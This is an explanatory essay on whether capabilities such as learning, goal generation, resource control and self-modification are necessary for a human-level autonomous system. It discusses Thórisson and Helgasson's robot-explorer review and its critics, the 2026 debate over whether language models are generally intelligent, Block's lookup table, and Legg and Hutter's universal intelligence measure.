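# Which Capabilities a Human-Level Autonomous System Needs, Judged Without a Theory of Intelligence

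## What the question asks and where it comes from

The question is whether anyone can show, without a theory of intelligence, that a human-level autonomous system needs a particular capability. Such a system would handle about the range of tasks a person can, in conditions its makers did not foresee, without step-by-step direction. Artificial intelligence research has always aimed to build one, as well as machines that do particular tasks well. Since the 1950s, researchers have listed abilities the system must have. The lists regularly include learning and, in varying words, generating its own goals, controlling its own computation and time, and modifying its own workings. Researchers have based the lists on engineering experience, comparison with people and animals, and thought experiments. There is no accepted theory of intelligence to base them on.

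### A robot sent anywhere

One of the fullest attempts to answer this question is *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgasson, 2012), a review of cognitive architectures, which are large software designs that try to combine abilities such as memory, reasoning and learning in one system. Thórisson and Helgasson, both at Reykjavik University, wanted a standard for judging these designs, so they imagined a robot explorer that someone could set down without special preparation on Mars, in the Sahara, in the Amazon jungle or in the deep sea. Its body can withstand the conditions and it has some general knowledge, but it has no information about the mission, only the broad goals of exploring and surviving while it does so. Neither the robot nor its makers know beforehand which place it will land in or how that place may change. Thórisson and Helgasson then scored nine architectures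 against this standard.

They reason that the robot's surroundings yield far more sensory data than its processor can handle, so it has to choose which data to process and how thoroughly. They call this choice attention. To choose well, the robot needs some expectation of what is about to happen, so it must be able to predict.

Prediction then has to work together with reasoning. A robot can't rely on trial and error, because some mistakes, such as driving off a cliff, are irreversible. It must also infer many of the causes at work in an unfamiliar place, because it can't see them. To do this, it has to build models of its environment, which it can then use for further reasoning and prediction.

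These steps are not equally firm. The first is nearly certain, since a processor that receives more than it can handle will leave something out, and the only open question is whether it leaves out the right things. The step from attention to expectation is weaker. Ymir, one of the architectures under review, ignores some data by switching software modules off, under rules that programmers wrote in advance. Thórisson and Helgasson call this crude, but it is a kind of attention, and a fixed rule of that sort can select data without forecasting anything. Such rules suit the explorer poorly, because programmers who do not know whether the robot is going to a desert or a sea floor can write only very general rules about what to ignore. The argument depends largely on that initial ignorance, so it is weaker for any system whose makers have a fair idea of where it will work.

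The last step has the least support. The authors add that the robot can also examine and reason about itself and improve its own operation, perhaps including its methods of learning, but nothing earlier in the chain leads to this ability.

### Four themes and four capabilities

Thórisson and Helgasson drew four themes from the example. Real-time operation means keeping pace with events in the world. It covers how long the system works before it accepts new information, how quickly it can switch from one thing to another, and how far ahead it can plan. Resource management means setting priorities when data arrive faster than the system can process them. It also includes deciding which goals should be active. Learning means improving performance over time, whether from the system's own actions, from watching others or from instruction. They use "meta-learning" to mean any way a system improves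 its performance by changing how it learns or how it controls its inner workings.

The list does not quite match the argument that precedes it. Resource management covers attention, but the four themes do not include prediction, reasoning and models, which the authors worked hardest to establish. They picked the themes as good indicators of how autonomous a system is, and assumed that memory, perception, reasoning and planning were also necessary. Learning was almost certain to be on the list because their working definition of an autonomous system already included it.

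The four capabilities are learning, goal generation, resource control and self-modification. All but goal generation come from the 2012 themes. Learning carries over and means lasting improvement in performance caused by experience. Resource control means deciding how to use limited computation, memory, attention, time and energy, but not acquiring more of them. It covers both resource management and much of real-time operation, because the explorer's time is limited by the end of the mission and by any threats it faces. Self-modification, a system's directed change to its own workings, was called "meta-learning" in 2012. Renaming it leaves "meta-learning" free for its narrower and more usual sense of improving one's own way of learning. It was disputed from the start whether autonomy needs any of these capabilities.

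Goal generation, the production of aims that nobody supplied, was not one of the review's themes, but critics raised it. *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: Commentary and Response* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012) collected replies to the review from other researchers, including Cristiano Castelfranchi of Italy's National Research Council. He thought goals and motivation deserved a more central place, arguing that resources are only means. In his view, a system that is short of energy or time seems to be choosing between resources but is really deciding which goal comes first, so an account of resource management that neglects motivation leaves out what ranks the goals. He also called "goal autonomy" a crucial dimension. A system with goal autonomy follows its own motives rather than executing orders with some freedom over means and timing.

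In their answer to Castelfranchi, Thórisson and Helgasson said that one kind of autonomy they had in mind might correspond to this. They went further in a reply to another critic, writing that full autonomy requires a system to make its own goals and to decide for itself whether to accept a goal from someone else. That is a much stronger demand than anything in the robot example, where the explorer receives its goals from its makers and only has to work out on the spot what those goals require.

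In the same exchange, Vassilis Cutsuridis, then at King's College London, complained that the review had started with resource management and meta-learning before anyone had mastered more basic functions such as perception, memory or decision making. Thórisson and Helgasson replied that they had never called those functions less important, and that neither they nor anyone else "knows the complete list of necessary and sufficient functions" for artificial general intelligence, the field's usual name for machine intelligence of human breadth. Yet in the next few lines they called their own four functions necessary. The two statements are compatible, since a person can be sure of some entries without having the whole list. But if there is no theory from which to derive those four, it is unclear what their confidence was based on.

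Other lists do not settle the matter. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, gave five features that a system should have if it is to evolve "intelligence of human order". It must be able to represent every possible behaviour and to express interesting changes of behaviour simply. Nearly all its behaviour must be improvable, including the mechanism that does the improving. It needs some notion of partial success, because clear successes on hard problems are too rare to learn from. It must also be able to make subroutines, which are procedures it can reuse as units. This list includes self-improvement but not control of time and computation. Ten years after the robot, Thórisson and Minsky (2022), in *The Future of AI Research*, argued that the necessary components must include the unification of causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development, again cautioning that these might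 not be enough. One can read the later list as a regrouping of the earlier one, but the two lists alone do not show whether the requirements changed or only the headings.

In a 2014 interview, Muehlhauser's *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, Thórisson criticized studying the brain piece by piece. He said that someone who does not know what the pieces are cannot know when all of them have been found. Anyone who compiles a list of requirements for a machine has the same problem.

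### What a theory would supply

Steam engines went through a similar period. In 1824, when they were already draining England's mines and driving its ships, Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that their theory was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them proceeded "almost by chance". A list of what an engine must have, based on the engines that worked at that time, would have included a furnace, a boiler, steam, a cylinder with a piston, and a condenser, where cold water turns the steam back into liquid.

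Carnot asked what any heat engine must have, whatever substance it uses. He answered that heat has to pass from a warmer body to a colder one. An engine therefore needs a colder body, because heat produces no motion without somewhere cooler to go. It doesn't need steam, since air, alcohol vapour or even a metal bar that expands and contracts can do the same job. Carnot pointed out that the need for cold also applied to some high-pressure engines that seemed to run without it, because they had no condenser and released their steam into the open air. The atmosphere acted as their condenser, and could do so only because it was cooler than the steam.

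A theory of intelligence would define intelligence and derive which internal features produce it. Researchers could then use it to separate a function (what a system can do) from a mechanism (the part or process that does it), as Carnot separated the flow of heat from steam. They could work out which functions every system needs, which of them the surroundings can provide, and which set of them is enough. Carnot's work also shows that a sound claim about what is necessary can survive a mistaken account of what underlies it. He pictured heat as a fluid, caloric, which an engine passes along without using up. Physicists later abandoned that picture but kept his requirement of a temperature difference.

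Nobody has the equivalent for intelligence. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that there is barely any scientific understanding of the capabilities or weaknesses of current AI systems. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, place the field somewhere between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, between the first battery and the equations of electromagnetism. Engineers can make useful things but cannot yet explain why they work. Poggio and Gabrieli propose two principles, but these concern why neural networks can learn at all, and neither would help a designer decide whether an autonomous machine has to set its own goals. *Without a theory of intelligence*, an essay on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, allows that intelligence may turn out to be too messy for any general theory.

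### Three systems to think with

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them. A policy is the rule that maps the agent's goal and what it has observed to its next action. Programmers may write a policy by hand, or a training process may produce one. Either kind may stay fixed or keep changing at run time, when the system is in use. Many disputes about necessity depend on whether the policy changes at run time, because an ability used to build a system need not be present when the system runs.

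The large language model illustrates the difference. It is a neural network made up of adjustable numbers called weights, and its basic training consists of repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Ganguli estimates that this training covers about ten trillion words, compared with about a hundred million that a person encounters. Both this and the considerable further training that follows change the weights, but in the simplest form of use, nothing that happens at run time changes them.

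The first example is a model used to answer questions. Someone types a question, the model returns an answer, and the exchange ends. The answer may be better than most people could give, but people still choose the question and decide what to do with the answer.

A delegated worker is given a job and works on it alone for weeks. In his commentary on the 2012 review, Włodzisław Duch described a similar kind of program, one that searches the sites of scientific journals, collects results and uses them to build models of living organisms. He noted that such a program has to plan and to understand what it finds, but does not need a robot's body or real-time operation. The delegated worker would also have the breadth of a good research assistant, so that it could cope when a site changes its format or two papers contradict each other, and it could write to its employer when stuck.

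The third case is the unattended explorer, the robot of 2012, which has nobody to write to. It is the most demanding of the three and arguably requires more than human-level ability. Frank van der Velde, another commentator, objected that no human goes to Mars without special preparation, and that a person needs some twenty years of development before exploring anywhere. Thórisson and Helgasson answered that the case was hypothetical by design, and that a robot with a body built to survive has more room than a human to learn on the job. That is a fair defence of the example, but it also means that a human-level system in an office may be able to do without an ability that the explorer needs.

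A claim about what an autonomous system needs can be plausible for one of the three systems and doubtful for another. The claim that it must operate in real time is plausible for the explorer, which has only seconds to react to a rockslide, but doubtful for the delegated worker, which can spend an hour on a difficult paper and lose nothing. For the question-answering system, the claim means little more than that users dislike waiting.

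Builders have the most obvious reason to care which of these claims are true. Thórisson and Helgasson thought that, for most complex systems, adding real-time operation or meta-learning to an architecture designed without it was an intractable problem. If they are right, a builder who leaves out a necessary capability may have to start again. Including an unnecessary one takes effort and adds ways for the system to fail. An evaluator, who has to say what a finished system is fit for, needs to know whether a missing capability rules out a use. A test that finds no learning at run time shows that a system can't work unattended for weeks only if no system can do so without such learning. Otherwise, the test shows little more than that the mechanism is missing. Regulators face the same problem with higher stakes, because a rule that applies only to systems able to modify themselves will miss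 every dangerous system that lacks that ability.

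## Stating the claim: which system, and necessary in what sense

People can argue for a long time about whether an autonomous system needs some capability without noticing that they have different systems in mind. This happened in public in February 2026, after *Nature* ran *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in which four academics at the University of California San Diego answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In an account for the university, Erika Johnson explains that they looked for breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each field). They did not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a design that resembles the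 brain. They judged that the large language models of the time met this standard.

One objection they considered was that these models lack autonomy. They granted that the models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user sets them a task. "But intelligence does not require autonomy," they wrote. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treated as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. A reader quoted this answer in the discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

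Other researchers had already published what looks like the opposite view. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, calls full autonomy the most important aspect of AGI. Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, hold that a complete lack of autonomy is "surely inconsistent with general intelligence". It is hard to tell whether these statements contradict the *Nature* comment until each side defines intelligence and autonomy.

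### The oracle and its critics

Will Conner, replying on Daily Nous, found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. If that is right, a model that never forms goals is not generally intelligent, and the oracle comparison can't show otherwise because it assumes the point in dispute. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, gave a reason for requiring goals. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so something has to decide what is worth doing. If the user decides, the general intelligence is the user's, not the tool's.

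This argument is reasonable for the unattended explorer but much weaker for the question-answering system, because a person who types a question has already specified the task.

Daniel Story objected that the comment changes its definition. It first measures machines against what humans can do. When critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving about in the world, it calls the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias", although its own definition was anthropocentric from the start. Story wrote that a disembodied alien that communicates by radio might well be intelligent and still fail the stated definition because it has no control of movement. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes a similar slip in the comment, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and its author came to think the question was a bigger problem than the argument.

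The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to any definition that mentions only what a system does. A large enough lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible input, could handle any task done through a keyboard. He says people would call the table's programmers intelligent, but not the table. Maudlin accepts that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, but he thinks this is justified only because they have good reason to believe that other people produce the behaviour in much the same way as they do. Without that reason, behaviour would not be enough, just as a shopper can no longer recognise fruit at a glance once she learns that some of the fruit on the shelves is imitation.

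Vannacci (2026) took this further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Engineers know that language models work by statistical prediction of text, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without reference to understanding. Before calling a system intelligent, he would want evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does. That condition is too strong, because a machine that its makers fully understood could never meet it, and neither could people if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

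Much of this disagreement disappears once each writer names a target. Chen and colleagues are right that a system doesn't need to start work on its own if the target is to answer a wide range of questions well when asked. It does need to if the target is to do a job for weeks with nobody directing each step, and they never deny that. Maudlin asks instead which systems deserve the word "intelligent", but an employer can find out whether a delegated worker gets the job done without answering that question. The writers still disagree about how broad and reliable the models are, and about whether answering hard questions can require a system to set subgoals. If it can, some of Conner's requirement would apply even to an oracle.

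### Autonomous from what

The claim must specify what kind of autonomy the target system has, because people use "autonomous" to mean several different things. Castelfranchi considered this ambiguity the main weakness of the 2012 review that imagined the explorer. He wrote that autonomy is a relation, in that a system is autonomous from something and in some respect. It can be autonomous from its physical surroundings, so that its behaviour is more than an automatic response to stimuli. It can also be autonomous from other agents who might influence, control or exploit it. It may plan for itself but need permission to act, or be independent for one resource and dependent for another. Castelfranchi also described "autonomy in believing", which a system has when it draws on its own sources of information and can therefore resist a false report.

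The delegated worker is autonomous from its employer in choosing which journals to search, but not in choosing the subject. The explorer is autonomous from its makers in almost everything it does after it lands, though they gave it its broad goals.

Thórisson and Helgasson answered that they were not trying to define autonomy. They expected most people to agree that their robot would be autonomous, and they thought it was too early for finer distinctions. But even if everyone agrees that the robot is autonomous, it is a poor guide to what autonomy requires, because it is also isolated, short of energy and ignorant of where it is. Any of these conditions, rather than autonomy, could create the need for a capability.

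Later definitions use the word in quite different senses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes from robotics the idea that autonomy is the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. A program that runs calculations unattended in the background can score highly on that measure without needing any of the four capabilities. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent is autonomous when nobody retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. An agent could then become autonomous when its owner gave up the right to direct it, with no change to how it works. Autonomy in that sense requires no particular internal capabilities beyond whatever makes something an agent.

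Kugele and Franklin's definition sounds more demanding because it requires an agent to sense and act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Yet their examples include reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards that programmers normally define. An ordinary game-playing program could therefore count as autonomous, so their claim conflicts with the *Nature* comment much less than their title suggests.

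*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) uses "directed" autonomy to mean how much a system can accomplish once someone has told it to act on its own. This sense of autonomy best fits a human-level autonomous system, which may still do a job that someone gave it.

Someone stating a claim also has to say where the system ends. Mavridis, another commentator on the 2012 review, asked whether total self-sufficiency was a sensible goal. Human intelligence depends heavily on other people, including past generations through what they wrote. He proposed that researchers study a whole network of people and machines. A robot without a camera could ask a person nearby to look at something, and that person's eyes would in effect temporarily become part of the robot. Learning and resource management would then extend across the network.

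Thórisson and Helgasson replied that it makes little conceptual difference where the resources are, since searching the internet is much like turning one's head to see what lies in a new direction. They did not think any of their four themes became redundant. They have a point about processing power, because something must decide how to use the processors whether they are borrowed or owned. But if an employer decides each morning what the worker should do that day, the software may not need to set priorities itself. Whether the system needs that ability then depends on whether "the system" means the software alone or the whole network.

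A commenter on Leiter Reports raised the same difficulty about language models, arguing that no natural boundary separates one version of a model from the next, or one conversation from another with the same version. People choose the boundary, so anyone making a claim about a system has to say where it is. For the delegated worker, a practical choice is to define the system as the model, its saved notes and the software tools it runs, excluding the employer.

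### Definitions that contain their own answer

The 2012 review is also circular. Thórisson and Helgasson wanted to separate autonomy from automation. A washing machine is automatic once someone has started it, and they thought a car that drives itself from Boston to San Francisco might also be automatic rather than autonomous. They then described autonomous systems as ones that perform tasks despite unforeseen variations "through some type of automatic learning and adaptation", which makes learning necessary by definition.

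Suppose the car crossed the continent through storms, roadworks and closed bridges that its makers had not foreseen, and never learned anything on the way. It would be a strong candidate for a counterexample to the claim that such systems must learn, but the 2012 definition excludes it because a system that doesn't learn doesn't count as autonomous. The definition's authors said openly that it was informal and that they included learning in order to link autonomy with intelligence. That is a fair way to choose a research topic, but the definition can't also serve as evidence that autonomous systems must learn.

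Others have made the same assumption about learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, according to which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge "rather than on its own percepts and learning processes". Several later writers on AI agents adopted this definition and the assumption with it.

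A writer can make any of the four capabilities necessary by choosing a suitable definition, without observing any machines. Antonio Chella called the 2012 definition "a sort of smart shortcut" and proposed instead that an autonomous agent can change its internal structure by interacting with its environment during its operating life. His definition requires something close to self-modification. Kugele and Franklin's phrase "own agenda" similarly makes goals a requirement. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, which comes close to requiring the control of resources.

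Describing the target by results that someone outside the system could check avoids this problem. For the delegated worker, the target might be to keep a literature survey accurate for six weeks while journals redesign their sites and publish conflicting results. Learning isn't part of that description, so whether the worker has to learn remains an open question. When an employer does want a worker that gets better every week, learning is necessary only because the employer asked for it, and anyone making the claim should say so.

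### Necessary in what sense

"The explorer must be able to learn" can mean that an explorer without learning is a contradiction (logical necessity), that no physical object could do the job without learning (physical necessity), or that no engineering team could build an object that does the job without learning, given the team's methods and money (practical necessity). Each claim is weaker than the one before because it rules out fewer possible systems.

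Writers often move between these senses of "necessary" without saying so. In the 2012 review, Thórisson and Helgasson say that autonomy "can be envisioned without meta-learning", their term for self-modification. In their replies to critics, they list it among the necessary functions, but for a practical reason. They were not optimistic that anyone could achieve human-level artificial intelligence soon without it, because the system would be too complex for programmers to write by hand and would have to take over its own growth. The two statements are compatible, since engineers in 2012 could have needed self-modification even if it is not logically necessary. But a practical necessity holds only while engineers depend on the same methods. This one also concerns how people build the system, so it does not show that the finished system must keep modifying itself.

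Human childhood shows the difference between development and run time. Frank van der Velde pointed out that a child who has not learned a language by about the age of twelve will never fully master one. Experience can shape a structure for language in the young brain because the brain is plastic, meaning that it readily changes its own connections. He suggested that this plasticity later declines for a good reason, since new experience might otherwise erase what a person already knows. An ability can thus be essential for becoming competent but much reduced in the competent adult. Thórisson and Helgasson answered that the decline is a biological limitation, and that a machine might need its plasticity again if its tasks or surroundings changed. Van der Velde's point applies best to a system whose tasks and surroundings are stable.

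Claims should also be about functions rather than mechanisms, unless there is an argument for requiring a particular mechanism. Wang imagined two reasoning programs that use the same rule. Program A has the rule built in, while program B stores it as a statement alongside its other knowledge. If both programs revise the rule, observers will say that A has changed how it learns and that B has merely learned something. Wang thought it unfair to call A more autonomous on those grounds. A claim that every autonomous system must revise its built-in rules would exclude B, even though B has made the same revision.

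All of these choices fit into one template:

> Every system that meets target T in environments E with resources R has capability C.

"Every system" covers possible systems as well as existing ones, and the kind of necessity determines which possible systems count. R includes memory, computation, time, energy and any help from outside the boundary. C must specify whether the capability is a function or a mechanism, and whether the system must have it at run time or only during development.

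The job might be to keep a literature survey accurate for six weeks (T), while journals change in ways the system's makers did not foresee (E), with one server and one question a day to its employer (R). The completed claim would then be that every physically possible system that does this job under these conditions improves its performance through experience at run time (C). This may be false, and one system that does the job under the same conditions without improving in this way would disprove it.

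The template also shows when a result about one system carries over to another. Fewer systems qualify when the target is harder or the range of environments is wider, so any capability necessary for an easier job is also necessary for a harder job that includes it. The harder job may also require capabilities that the easier one doesn't. More resources let more systems qualify, including wasteful ones, so a capability that is necessary on a small computer may be unnecessary on an enormous one.

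If no system can survive absolutely anywhere, the claim that every system that does so can learn is true but empty, because it is equally true that every such system is painted red. The 2012 robot comes close to this problem because it has to cope with "virtually any environment".

### A table with every answer

Maudlin's lookup table has a long history. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the version that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981, now known as Blockhead. In it, a very large and clever team spends a very long time devising the best answer to anything a judge might ask, and the machine only has to find the right entry.

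The same trick works for an agent that acts over time. At each step the agent receives an observation, and its table needs an entry for every possible history of observations so far. Suppose that each observation carries 20 bits of information, which allows about a million different observations and is far less than a camera delivers. Over 100 steps, the number of possible histories is

(2^20)^100 = 2^2000, or about 10^602.

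The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store one entry, the table would run out of atoms at the fourteenth step. A complete table is therefore physically impossible, although it is logically possible.

What the table refutes depends on how the claim is stated. Suppose the explorer slips on wet rock at step 10. The entries for histories that include the fall can make it cross wet rock more slowly from then on, so an observer would see a robot that had learned from its mistake. But the table hasn't changed, and the robot has only moved to a different entry. The robot learns if learning means lasting improvement caused by experience, but not if it means a change in the stored instructions. The table is therefore a logical counterexample to the claim about the mechanism, but not to the claim about the function.

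Some people answered Maudlin's example by saying that the table would be too big to exist. He replied on Daily Nous that this is true but beside the point, because he was making "a conceptual point" about whether behaviour amounts to intelligence. He is right for that purpose, but the size is decisive for someone who wants to know what a working explorer must contain, because such a table could not be built. Maudlin added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be larger than the universe, but this follows only if one already accepts that the models are unintelligent.

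Physics rules out the complete table, so any system that copes with so many histories must treat large numbers of them alike and work out its responses from something far more compact. A thermostat does this too, by ignoring everything except the present temperature. Most of the 10^602 histories would never occur because the world is regular, but makers who don't know where the explorer will land can't easily tell which ones to leave out. The calculation therefore shows that some compression is necessary, but not whether the compact replacement has to be a learner or could be a set of rules that programmers wrote in advance. Some mathematical theorems let us draw stronger conclusions from good performance, but they require stronger assumptions.

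Block's team also did a great deal of thinking before the machine answered anything. The table seems to work with almost no internal capabilities only if we define the system as the finished table at run time, which excludes the capabilities the team used during its years of work.

### Four tests and how they mislead

Even without a theory of intelligence, we can test a completed claim in four ways. The most decisive is to look for a counterexample, because a single system that meets the target in the stated conditions without the capability refutes the claim. The usual mistake is to offer a system that meets a different target, such as citing a question-answering model to show that an explorer needs no goals of its own. A supposed counterexample may also have the capability in a form that nobody recognised, as the table-driven robot does.

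Failing to find a counterexample proves little, because there are so few systems to search. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, reduces thirty candidate requirements to twenty-three and notes that human intelligence is the only example available, "a sample of one". To avoid mistaking human habits for general needs, Bakshi keeps a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it and at least two of four independent traditions support it (AI research, anthropology, law and economics). The first condition is the right one, but the second can do little to show that a requirement meets it, because anthropologists, lawyers and economists all study the same species. Their agreement is evidence about only one case. If Chen and colleagues are right, there is now a second case, and it lacks several things that people have.

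Another approach is to remove the capability from a working system and see what happens. Kugele and Franklin use an informal version of this test. They believe people with reduced autonomy may lose interest in activities, have trouble paying attention or make involuntary movements, as in Tourette's syndrome, and they infer that no general intelligence could lack autonomy altogether. But people with Tourette's syndrome are generally intelligent, so the example is evidence against the claim at least as much as for it.

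Even a clean removal shows only that one system depended on one part. Removing the condenser from an early low-pressure steam engine would have stopped it, but Carnot knew of high-pressure engines that ran without one. A removal can also appear harmless because the trial was too easy. A delegated worker that has lost the ability to learn may do well for an afternoon but fail in the third week.

Unlike an experiment or a search through existing machines, a derivation can cover systems that nobody has built. We start from premises about the task and the system's limits and work out what must follow. For example, the explorer must select data because its processor is limited. A derivation goes wrong when a premise already contains the conclusion, as in the 2012 definition of autonomy. It can also go wrong at the last step, when someone gives the result a name that implies more than was shown.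 "Some data must go unprocessed" is a much weaker conclusion than "the system needs attention" if attention includes expectations about the future. Writing the conclusion in plain words before naming it helps prevent this mistake.

The last test is to ask who or what does the work if the system does not. For example, users choose the questions for a question-answering system, and its developers arranged for it to learn before they released it. If someone outside the boundary reliably supplies an ability, the system does not need its own. This test gives the wrong answer when the help is available in the laboratory but missing in the environments the claim is about. It is also useless if the boundary is too wide, because a network that contains people contains every human ability. Outside help can also create a need, since a worker that may write to its employer when it is stuck has to be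 able to tell that it is stuck.

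## Comparing what rival theories of intelligence require

Deriving the need for a capability requires premises, which a theory of intelligence would supply. Researchers have proposed several theories, but none is generally accepted. If theories that agree on little else all required the same capability, that would be some evidence that the capability is needed, unless each author had included it in their definition of intelligence.

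### An ideal agent with unlimited time

The most exact proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They took the common features of many informal definitions and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

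Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score. The agent, π, is a policy that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

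Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

To get the highest possible score, an agent would consider every environment that fits its history, weight each one by its simplicity, and choose the action with the greatest expected reward. Hutter had already defined this ideal agent and called it AIXI. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity used to weight the environments.

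Learning raises an agent's score. Suppose two equally simple environments each last a hundred turns. One gives a reward of 0.01 each time the agent presses left, and the other gives the same reward for pressing right. An agent that always presses left gets 1.00 in the first and nothing in the second. An agent that starts with left and switches if no reward arrives gets 1.00 and 0.99, almost twice as much in total. Legg and Hutter similarly compare IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a very simple program that records which actions were rewarded. The simple program scores higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

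AIXI is given its final goal, which is to collect as much reward as it can from each environment. It may still act as if it had set itself a subgoal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, so an agent that looks two turns ahead will climb just by comparing the two totals, without having made reaching the top a goal.

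AIXI does not need resource control either. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits while the agent thinks, so the agent loses nothing by thinking longer. If the explorer's battery were part of the environment, AIXI would manage it well, but AIXI's own computation happens outside the environment and uses none of its resources. Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026) also lists AIXItl, a version that works within fixed limits on time and program length, but working within limits is different from deciding how to use the resources they allow.

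AIXI also does not modify itself. Its policy is a fixed function, and its behaviour changes only because the history it takes as input grows longer. Nothing in the environment can damage or alter that function, whereas a real explorer's computer is exposed to the same dust as its wheels.

Legg and Hutter's formula places no limits on what is inside the agent, which could even be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. This suits a measure meant to apply to anything, but it also leaves their theory of intelligence incomplete, because they define intelligence without deriving which internal features produce it.

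### The choice of reference machine

Even the result about learning depends on the choice of reference machine, which Legg and Hutter thought was almost harmless. A program's length depends on the machine, much as a text's length depends on its language. Switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert between them. Legg and Hutter expected this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight halves with each bit added to its shortest program, so a difference of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024.

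On a different reference machine, the program for the left-paying button environment could be ten bits shorter than the program for the right-paying one, which would give it 1,024 times the weight. If the right-paying environment has a weight of 1, the agent that always presses left then scores 1,024 and the agent that switches scores 1,024.99. Learning nearly doubled the score in the earlier example, but here it improves the score by less than a tenth of one per cent.

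Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this problem is general. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI itself can score close to the minimum if its reference machine differs from the one used to measure it.

Their proof relies on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from it. If this environment has a very short program on the reference machine, AIXI initially assigns a probability near 1 to any departure ending its rewards permanently. It keeps to the policy as long as the rewards are reasonably high, so it never gets evidence that this belief is wrong. In a task that rewards predicting the next bit, it can get stuck predicting only a third of the bits correctly,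 although random guessing would get half right.

Hutter helped develop the measure and co-wrote the paper that exposed its weakness. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is only a "relative theory of intelligence". A uniquely natural reference machine would solve the problem, but the one serious attempt they describe failed to find one. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests a symmetry condition that might help identify one, but grants that such properties remain elusive. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

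A defender could reply, probably correctly, that these reference machines are contrived and that learning would help on any ordinary one. But calling a machine ordinary requires a judgement about which environments a system is likely to meet, and that judgement comes from knowledge of the world, not from the formula.

The same paper includes a finite table of AIXI's first moves, similar to Block's lookup table. The table scores almost as well as AIXI because rewards far in the future add little to the total. No program could compute the tables for every length, but each finite table exists mathematically. Universal intelligence therefore requires at most that a system respond to its history as a learner would, which it can do without changing its stored instructions.

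### Scarce computation and scarce experience

Pei Wang made the opposite assumption about resources when he defined intelligence in 2019 as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In his commentary *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) called this the most important definition so far. He argued that even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting variables for anyone to work out every case beforehand and store it in a table. Every task takes time and energy, and so does thinking about it. People do a great deal by routine, but we would hardly call them intelligent if they did nothing else.

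Wang's definition requires learning, through the word "adaptation", and a shortage of resources. Read strictly, it therefore excludes AIXI, which never runs short of computation. The definition doesn't mention goals, but Thórisson wanted to include them. He pointed out that sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket and that species adapt through evolution, and he did not want to count either as intelligence. He therefore proposed "discretionarily constrained adaptation", in which the agent or someone else can add arbitrary constraints, such as washing the dishes without breaking them or finishing before noon. The agent must also be able to invent constraints when its goals conflict, as when a teacher decides to grade assignments in the morning to keep the afternoon free for writing.

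Thórisson thought that intelligence undeniably requires the ability to create sensible goals. He wrote that trying to build a generally intelligent machine without it "seems tautological", by which he presumably meant self-contradictory. If so, the requirement follows from his definition of intelligence and is not independent evidence about what a delegated worker has to do. His examples are also fairly modest. In one, a teacher already wants to get the grading and writing done, and only invents a schedule.

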